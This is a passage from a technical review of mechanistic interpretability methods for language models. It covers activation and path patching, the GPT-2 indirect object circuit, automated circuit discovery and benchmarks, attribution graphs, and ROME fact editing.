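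Kumon and Yanaka also inferred the connections between the steps. They patched one component at a time and inferred the order of the flow from the components' depth and position. They did not test whether head 7.5 uses the output of the early MLP blocks, which would require a patch that changes only what one component receives from another.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between locating a circuit and confirming that it implements a generalisable rule. By its standard, patching studies should show that a result holds for new words, templates and distractors. Kumon and Yanaka meet this standard fairly well. Their maps stay much the same on the separate vocabulary, unlike the scores from distributed alignment search, a trained method covered in a later section. They also patched 20 naturally occurring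 sentences with embedded questions, and the same three heads scored highly. The sample is small and covers only one sentence type, but the result makes it less likely that the heads respond to a quirk of the templates.

### Polarity items take different routes

The polarity maps differ between constructions. With "No student has liked any", some of the important attention blocks are in earlier layers, so the information reaches the final position sooner. Conditionals and superlatives differ in which attention and MLP blocks score highest at that position.

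This counts against a simple theory of how models handle "any". In a classic linguistic account, "any" can appear wherever a claim about a general class implies the same claim about a narrower one. "No student owns a dog" implies "No student owns a poodle", so "any" can follow "No student". Jumelet and colleagues (2021) argued that a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, applies a single such test to all polarity constructions. If Pythia did the same, we would expect one set of components to recur in all eight maps.

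Kumon and Yanaka suggest that polarity items require the model to combine syntax with the meaning of the licensor, in ways that vary between constructions. That is plausible, since "if", "fastest" and "no" have little in common as words. Linguists have also moved away from a single licensing condition, partly because "any" appears in questions, which the classic account does not cover. But the maps don't test the explanation directly. The model might still use different components to compute the same property from each of these words, then act on that property in the same way. Finding different heads for different constructions is therefore stronger evidence against shared components than against a shared property.

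The polarity maps also use the one-word score described earlier, whereas the filler-gap scores are equivalent to comparing two words, so the two kinds of map aren't on quite the same scale. The choice of score can't by itself explain why the eight polarity constructions differ from one another, because they all use the same one.

### Training and model size

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so Kumon and Yanaka could repeat the sweep after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000 steps. They focused on embedded questions and pseudo-clefts. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a hand-annotated corpus of English web text.

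Scores for both constructions rose steadily. The residual-stream scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. The head scores differed in a similar way but rose faster for both constructions. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the model learns frequent constructions first, and that rarer ones later converge on the same mechanism. Scores also rose faster in earlier layers than in later ones, and they infer from this that the model builds the mechanism starting with the earlier layers.

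Some of this rise may come from the model getting better at the task. Kumon and Yanaka don't divide their score by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so a checkpoint that barely distinguishes "who" from "that" will have a pale map even if it already uses the right heads. To compare mechanisms across checkpoints, researchers should look at which cells stand out, or divide each map by its own gap. The evidence on frequency would also be stronger if the counts came from Pythia's training data, since the web corpus is only a proxy for it.

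The deeper models handled the filler in earlier layers, and a small group of shared heads appeared at every model size. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models had similar maps. They have the same number of layers and differ only in vector width, so width seems to matter little here. In the Gemma models, the important heads also came earlier than in Pythia-1B, and relative clauses scored higher than the other constructions. A layer number from one model therefore can't be carried over to another, even for the same sentences.

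### Turning up the heads

If the three heads carry the filler to the verb, strengthening their output might improve the model's performance on difficult sentences. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the activations of heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 in Pythia-1B by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5, then tested the model on BLiMP. Each BLiMP item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because BLiMP scores whole sentences, its results depend less on any single word than the patching measure does.

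Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap patterns, except where it was already near the ceiling and stayed the same. In most patterns with room to improve, accuracy rose steadily as the factor increased from 0.8 to 1.5. In one pattern, accuracy was higher at a factor of 0.8 than with the heads left unchanged. Accuracy also improved on kinds of gaps that the original pairs did not contain, such as those in subject position or after a preposition.

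Kumon and Yanaka show the BLiMP results only as bars, but they give figures for a second test. HANS asks whether one sentence follows from another, with items designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues. They amplified the filler-gap heads of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B:

| Factor | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

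The trend is in the predicted direction, but the model starts barely above the 50% expected from guessing and gains only 2.6 points. The BLiMP results are more informative because they cover many areas of grammar. Accuracy also rose noticeably for polarity items, quantifiers and binding (which governs words like "herself"), among others. The gain for polarity items is compatible with the maps, which show that those constructions differ from one another but don't rule out that these heads contribute to them. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The keys next to the counter". Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads may have a more general function, tracking dependencies across intervening structure, which a map built only from filler-gap sentences could not have revealed.

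Gains this broad could also mean that amplifying almost any heads helps, which could be tested by amplifying three randomly chosen ones. Timkey and Linzen ran this kind of control when they forced GPT-2's four subject-verb heads to attend to the wrong noun, then did the same to 500 random sets of four other heads. When they measured the effect on a pair of possible continuations, the random sets had the larger effect in 12.32% of resampled comparisons, so the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. When they measured the effect on the whole distribution over next words, the figure was 3.46%, which is significant at that level.

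### Agreement

Researchers were patching transformers to investigate subject-verb agreement well before these studies. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) replaced one neuron at a time in GPT-2 and two other transformers. Each "neuron" is a single entry of a vector as wide as the residual stream (768 entries in GPT-2 Small). The researchers sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. Examples include "The athlete", "The kids gently" and "The mother behind the cars", each followed by a verb.

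Let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one, and let y′ be the same ratio after the neuron takes its value from the sentence with the other subject number. The neuron's effect is the average of

y′ / y − 1.

This measure is exponential in the logit difference, so the strongest sites stand out on a map and the moderate ones nearly disappear. In the worked example, the patch moved the logit difference by 3.3 out of a possible 5.5. That patch scores e^3.3 − 1, or about 26, while a complete switch scores e^5.5 − 1, or about 244. A patch that recovers 60% of the logit difference therefore gets only 11% of the maximum score.

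Finlayson and colleagues plotted the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer and found two profiles. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects kept growing towards the last layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They concluded that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet, which is trained on words in many different orders, showed only the second profile. They conjectured that the varied word orders kept it from developing separate mechanisms.

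The invented grid at the start of this section suggests a simpler explanation. In the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction, so the effect of neurons at the subject's position would fall to zero there unless the subject was the final word. On this reading, the two profiles arise partly from the subject's position, and the upper-middle peak marks the depth at which information about its number moves to the position where the verb is predicted. This would also account for XLNet, which makes its prediction at the position of the missing word and so never at the subject. Finlayson and colleagues repeated the experiment with random weights and found almost no effect above layer 0. This shows that the effects come from training, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a random model hasn't learned agreement. The two mechanisms may still exist, but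 showing this would require patching the final position too, to see whether different components carry the number there in the two cases.

Other results from the study don't depend on this question. Larger versions of GPT-2 had lower peaks, spread over more layers. In GPT-2 Medium, structures with similar syntax shared more of their most important neurons. Finlayson and colleagues also tried intervening on attention heads but got no consistent, interpretable results.

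*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* later mapped agreement at the level of individual heads. It patched heads in five families of multilingual models, using prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]" in 29 languages, and compared each pair of languages by correlating their head scores. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, scoring heads by the recovered logit difference between two verb forms gave higher and less variable correlations than scoring them by the rise in the right form's logit. The second score is also high for heads that raise the right form's logit for reasons unrelated to the contrast, so the choice of measure affects how much the languages seem to share. English resembled the inflecting languages more in the third person singular, usually the only case where its present-tense verbs change.

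The main comparison ignores the sign of each score, so a head that promotes the right form in Spanish and suppresses it in Russian would count as shared. The prompts also mention conjugation and contain no second noun that the verb could wrongly agree with, so the model may be doing something closer to recalling a verb table than to handling agreement in ordinary text.

Patching alone could not show what the shared heads do, so the study also measured how much each head attends to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages tended to divide their attention similarly in both. However, a head's attention pattern doesn't always show its role. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorted the heads of its circuit by attention pattern. Some attend strongly from the verb to the subject, some spread their attention over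 all earlier words, and some attend mainly to their own position whether the subject is singular or plural. The analysis, which the paper calls inconclusive, does not establish what the last group contributes.

### Layers in rule reasoning

The same kind of map can show at which layers a model processes each part of a stated rule. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer short logic puzzles with "True", "False" or "Unknown". After training, the models were 93% to 96% accurate.

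For conditionals, they took a prompt such as "Dave is nice. If Dave is nice then he is happy" and replaced the activation at "happy" with the one at "great" from another prompt. They then asked "Is Dave great?" and counted how often the model answered as if the rule contained "great". In GPT-2, this happened about 50% of the time when the replacement was in the first layer and about 5% by layer 6. DeepSeek started around 30% and dropped near layer 4, and Gemma started around 25% and dropped near layer 7. By those depths, the relevant information from the word had apparently already moved to later positions.

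The results differed for rules about whole classes. Chauhan and colleagues replaced "nice" in "All blue things are nice" with "great" and asked "Are all blue things great?" The match rate never fell below about 40% in any model, and it was flat across the layers in DeepSeek and Gemma. They suggest that the models return to the predicate of such a rule in every layer but finish processing the consequent of a conditional early on. They call these interpretations speculative and note that their analysis does not identify mechanisms.

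This one in particular is open to doubt. If the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, a patch applied after the last layer to an earlier word can't change that answer. A match rate of 40% there would have to come from cases where the model gives the expected answer without any patch. The flat lines would then be a baseline, and might show no effect of the patch. The 5% floor for conditionals looks much closer to what we would expect, since GPT-2's ordinary error rate is 4%. Subtracting the match rate measured without a patch would show whether the two kinds of rule really differ.

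The punctuation results are easier to interpret because they change with depth. When Chauhan and colleagues patched the words of the first sentence, the match rate started high and then fell. When they patched only the full stop after that sentence in DeepSeek, the rate started at just over 20%, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then returned to 20%. In both DeepSeek and GPT-2, the peak at the full stop coincided with the drop for the sentence itself. This is the handover pattern again, with the full stop as an intermediate step between the sentence and the answer. Gemma showed almost no effect at the full stop, so this route is not common to all three models.

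## Narrowing from layers to heads and circuits

Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains twelve attention heads and an MLP block, and heads in the same layer can have opposite effects. On the "John and Mary" sentences, head 10.0 raises the score of the correct name while head 10.7 lowers it. If we patch the whole attention block of layer 10, we measure only the net effect, which could be small even though both heads matter.

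Patching heads one at a time solves this problem, but it doesn't show which later components use a head's output. Kumon and Yanaka didn't test that link when making their maps. A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, so describing one also requires testing the connections.

### Changing a single connection

Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, the input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs. Suppose we want to know whether head A affects a later head B. In the base run, B receives A's output plus everything else in the stream. Path patching changes only A's term in that sum:

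new input to B = old input to B − A(base) + A(source)

All other components still receive A(base). If the model's preference changes, the information must have travelled from A to B. Ordinary patching replaces A's output for every later component, so it can't distinguish this route from the others.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study GPT-2 Small. Their version also counts any MLP blocks between A and B as part of the connection, so it takes a few more steps:

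1. Run the model on the base and source inputs and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the base input with A set to its source value and all other heads held at their base values. Let the MLP blocks recompute, and save the input that B receives.
3. Run it on the base input again, give B the saved input, and let everything after B recompute. Record the logit difference.

Researchers can also restrict the change to B's queries, keys or values, to see whether A affects where B attends or what it copies. If the receiver is the final logits instead of another head, the result measures A's direct effect on the output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique to any number of paths through a network, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

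GPT-2 Small has about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers. Wang and colleagues avoided testing them all by starting at the output and working backwards. They found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 Small remains the standard example in this field, although the model is tiny by current standards. The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. For the source inputs, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

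Path patching to the logits identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the heads mentioned earlier that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

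The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching to their queries picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from the final word to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four connections at once, the name movers put more attention on the first "John" and less on "Mary". The four heads are called S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject. Patching to their values then led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

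| Class | Attends from | Attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | Register that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | "went" | Register the same thing, using the output of the previous token heads |
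| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | the final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | the final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | the final "to" | varies | Take over if researchers remove the name movers |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers, because Wang and colleagues tested both where these heads attend and what they write. For the duplicate token heads, the researchers checked attention on random sequences but did not confirm that the heads write positions. They also left out some planned checks on the induction heads. They did not intervene on the MLP blocks when building the circuit. Removing any single MLP block other than the first did little damage, but removing all the MLP blocks after the first left the model unable to do the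 task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads and leaves the role of the MLP blocks unexplained.

### From the circuit to a rule

Wang and colleagues summarise what the heads compute as a short algorithm:

1. List the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

The duplicate token and induction heads supply the information for step 2, the S-inhibition heads carry it out, and the name movers perform step 3. Matching the heads to these steps turns a diagram of 26 heads into a rule system that makes predictions about new sentences.

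Narrowing to heads also lets us test whether the model uses the variables in the rule. Step 2 refers to names, but the heads that detect repetition seem to pass on a position. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with one that indicated a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement came from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same positions, it fell by less than 8% of that amount. A more accurate rule would therefore store where the repeated name first occurred and output the name from the other position. This is still a simplification, because the S-inhibition heads also send a weaker signal about the name itself.

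A simpler rule, "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause", gives the same answers on all the original sentences. Separating the two rules requires sentences in which both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The subject rule still gives "Mary", but the duplicate rule removes both names and has no answer. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In a control where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it ranked "John" higher only 0.4% of the time. The subject rule can't explain the drop in logit difference when "Mary" is repeated. But the model still ranked "Mary" higher in more than three quarters of those cases, which the duplicate rule doesn't explain.

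### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. F(M) is the average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) is the average logit difference with every head outside the circuit C removed.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of F(M), so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion.

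Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers remove the same heads from both. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the quantity

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the circuit omits a component that can do the same job as K, removing K will damage the circuit more than the model. The full circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, and the smaller circuit did much worse. However, when Wang and colleagues chose K head by head to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Both circuits failed this test by similar amounts, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

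Minimality requires that, for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v along with K has a clearly different effect from removing K alone. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because Wang and colleagues could choose a different K for each head to bring out its effect.

### Automated search

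Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching and inspection. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Starting at the output and moving towards the input, ACDC replaces the activation on one edge with its value from the source run. It then measures the increase in KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how much the output distribution differs from the original model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently, then tests the next edge in the pruned graph.

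Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC's main drawback is that it needs a separate run of the model for every edge, so a graph with 32,000 edges takes 32,000 runs over the chosen sentences. The results also depend on the threshold, the source inputs, the measure and sometimes the order in which ACDC tests edges. In two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The usual advice is to prefer activations from other inputs, and a researcher who didn't already know the program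 couldn't tell which result to trust.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. If e is the activation on an edge and L is the measure, such as the logit difference, then

effect of patching the edge ≈ (e_source − e_base) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken in the base run. The gradient says how fast L changes as e starts to move, and the formula assumes that L keeps changing at that rate all the way to the source value. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, so edge attribution patching (EAP) needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

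EAP's estimates are often poor. On a task in a small model where Syed and colleagues could patch every edge, the estimates correlated only weakly with the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. EAP nevertheless recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because EAP only has to rank the important edges near the top, which it can do without estimating their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison. They also found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps works better than EAP alone.

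EAP fails completely when the gradient of the chosen measure is zero. The gradient of KL divergence from the unpatched model is zero in the base run, because nothing has changed yet and the divergence is at its minimum. Researchers therefore have to use another measure, such as the logit difference.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the error by measuring the gradient at several points between the base and source inputs. Suppose the gradient formula gives 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at five points. EAP uses only the first value and estimates an effect of 2.0, whereas EAP-IG averages all five and estimates 0.8. Using five points takes roughly five times as much computation as EAP. One variant of EAP-IG interpolates between the input vectors, and a slower one interpolates between activations layer by layer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction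 to the basic estimate.

A gradient estimate is only as informative as the measure it tracks. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to anchoring. It checks that its measure follows the model's anchoring behaviour before searching for a circuit.

A third kind of search learns a mask over all the edges at once, with a penalty for keeping too many. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied this to CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times as large as the models usually used in automated search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in GPT-2, Edge Pruning's circuits needed less than half as many edges as those from ACDC or EAP for the same faithfulness. The result can depend on the mask's starting values and the size of the penalty.

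### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. For a circuit C, a model N and an empty circuit ∅ in which everything is patched, they define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference. They compute f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The main score is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. The table gives this score for four combinations of task and model. In the multiple-choice task the answer is stated in the prompt, and the science questions are at grade-school level.

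| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions (easy), Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
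| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average, though plain EAP was often close. The comparison does not include ACDC. Patching every edge individually did badly on Qwen, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to use fewer examples for this method, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Whole components score poorly partly because the benchmark counts each one as including all its outgoing edges.

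The small circuits that a person could read have little effect on the score. Because the score averages evenly over the proportion of edges in the circuit, circuits with less than 2% of the edges account for only 2% of the range. If they recovered none of the model's preference, this would add 0.02 to the score, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 is not a good reason to choose one method over another.

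Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether a method finds the right edges. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, EAP-IG with interpolated activations scored 0.81. EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, which had the best average faithfulness, scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams that tried to improve on these scores. One team combined three gradient estimates with a learned mask, which lowered Qwen's multiple-choice score to 0.04. Another resampled the training data and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Its method gave some of the best results on the indirect object task but scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

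The shared task also has a second score, the average of f, for which higher is better. The combined method reached 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. An average above 1 means the circuits tend to favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, for example because they leave out the negative name movers. The score is useful for finding components that help with a task, but a circuit that favours the right name more strongly than the model does is not an accurate account of the model.

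### Circuits as logic gates

Most of these searches put source activations into a base run and keep the edges that do damage. As the earlier example with components A, B and C showed, this misses inputs that can replace each other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run each search in both directions and use the differences to label the edges. They distinguish three ways in which a component can combine its inputs:

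| Gate | What the component needs | Found by corrupting a normal run | Found by restoring a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all its inputs | yes | no |
| OR | any one input | no | yes |
| ADDER | nothing in particular, as each input adds its own effect | yes | yes |

In practice, ACDC and learned masks find one of an OR gate's two inputs when they corrupt a normal run. Once ACDC removes the first input, the second becomes essential, so which one it keeps depends on the order of the search. EAP finds neither input. In a toy OR gate from Chen and colleagues, the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the number of active inputs. When both inputs are active, x is 2 and the output is flat, so the gradient is zero.

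On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the gate labels fit the circuit found by hand. AND gates mostly join heads of different classes. For example, the name movers need input from both the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads. OR gates mostly join heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates contribute the most to the output. To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two inputs from each gate. Removing one input hardly affected OR gates, and removing a second made little further difference to AND gates.

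The labels make a list of edges more like a logical formula, but they depend on a choice about how many edges each search returns. Chen and colleagues assume that the two searches should return equal numbers of edges. If one returns many more, some ADDER edges get the wrong label. The labels also depend on which input counts as normal. If "is" requires both A and B to register a singular subject, then a plural registered by either one is enough to prevent "is", so an AND gate for "is" is an OR gate for "are".

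Removing the circuits found by the combined search from the model leaves less of the behaviour intact, so these circuits are more complete. They are no more faithful overall, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is largely theoretical.

### Training a model to predict the result

Another way to save computation is to train a language model to predict what a patch will do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) patched Qwen3-8B on pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the output would change and what it would become, given the prompt, the location of the patch and the replacement vector.

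| Model making the prediction | Whole prediction correct | Content of the output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 5.0% | 18.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Qwen's ten-point advantage over Llama is consistent with this, but Qwen may just be better at reading vectors in its own format. In a related experiment on describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100). Li and colleagues suggest that similar activations between models explain such results.

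More than a third of the trained model's predictions were wrong, so it could help choose which patches to run but could not replace running them. The predictions also don't identify heads or connections, because each patch covers a quarter of the model's layers at one token position.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks can each have several functions, so a circuit made of them may still be hard to interpret. Attribution graphs use learned features as nodes instead. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current form in 2025, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that implements it. The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools.

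The method relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of an MLP block from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later MLP blocks, which makes the graphs sparser but the transcoder harder to train. A model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks is called a replacement model.

To build a graph for one prompt, the library runs the model and records the active features. It then holds the attention weights and rescaling steps fixed at their values from that run. This makes the input to each feature a weighted sum of earlier features and token vectors, so one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. The library repeats this for each feature and for the most probable next words, then prunes the weak nodes and edges. Users can also trace the difference between two logits, which suits a comparison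 of "are" and "is".

Hanna and colleagues show a graph for Gemma-2 2B on the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", in which one feature appears to fire at the end of plural noun subjects. A person has to label the features and decide which ones to group together. The library therefore lets users set a feature to a new value and rerun the model to check whether the output changes as the labelled graph predicts.

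The largest omission is how attention patterns arise. A graph with fixed attention weights can show information moving from "keys" to "cabinet" but not why a head attended to "keys". In the indirect object circuit, it would leave out the central step, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. The graph would show "Mary" reaching the output but not why it was "Mary" rather than "John". Hanna and colleagues point to work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream to address this.

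Transcoders also reproduce the MLP blocks imperfectly. The graph represents the difference between the real and predicted outputs as error nodes, which have effects but no interpretation. If much of the influence on "are" comes from error nodes, the graph may have missed an important part of the mechanism, even if the labelled part looks sensible.

The edge weights are exact only for the replacement model with its attention held fixed. In the real model, changing an early feature could also change where later heads attend. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a researcher who wants a rule for agreement has to compare graphs for many sentences, with both singular and plural subjects.

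## Checking whether a located layer does the work

After patching identifies a location, researchers often test it by changing the model there and checking whether the output changes as expected. The best-known example is factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points. At that position, restoring MLP blocks raised it by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention blocks by only 1.6.

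Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while holding the MLP blocks at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring one of the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring a higher one still worked, so the effect of the lowest layers depends on the MLP blocks above them. They concluded that when the model reaches the end of "Space Needle", MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve what it has learned about the Space Needle, and attention in later layers then copies this to the end of the prompt.

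To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. Given a "key" vector k that represents the subject, the matrix returns a "value" vector Wk that holds facts about it. ROME records the key k* that the layer computes at the end of the subject's name, then searches for a value v* that makes the model predict a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. Finally, it replaces W with

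Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the error v* − Wk*. This is the change that makes Ŵk* equal v* while disturbing the other entries as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the original prompt and on rewordings. It also shows how often the old answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

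| | New answer, original prompt | New answer, rewordings | Old answer kept, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to reworded prompts when made around layer 18, near the peak found by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this match to confirm that the located MLP blocks store the facts. However, they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

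### Do traced layers make the best edits?

Tracing effects and editing success may both peak in the middle layers on average, yet be unrelated for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods normally target. If the trace shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6 than for those that trace to layer 17.

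For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured what share of the right answer's probability returned when they restored MLP blocks around a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer with ROME and measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between the two measurements was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the layers they tested, layer choice explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration measurement raised this only to 94.8%.

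ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer except the last, which leaves little variation for the trace to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects how much worse edits do in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results in GPT-2 XL, with other measures of success and with zeros in place of noise. They also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for the trace to explain, but the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing.

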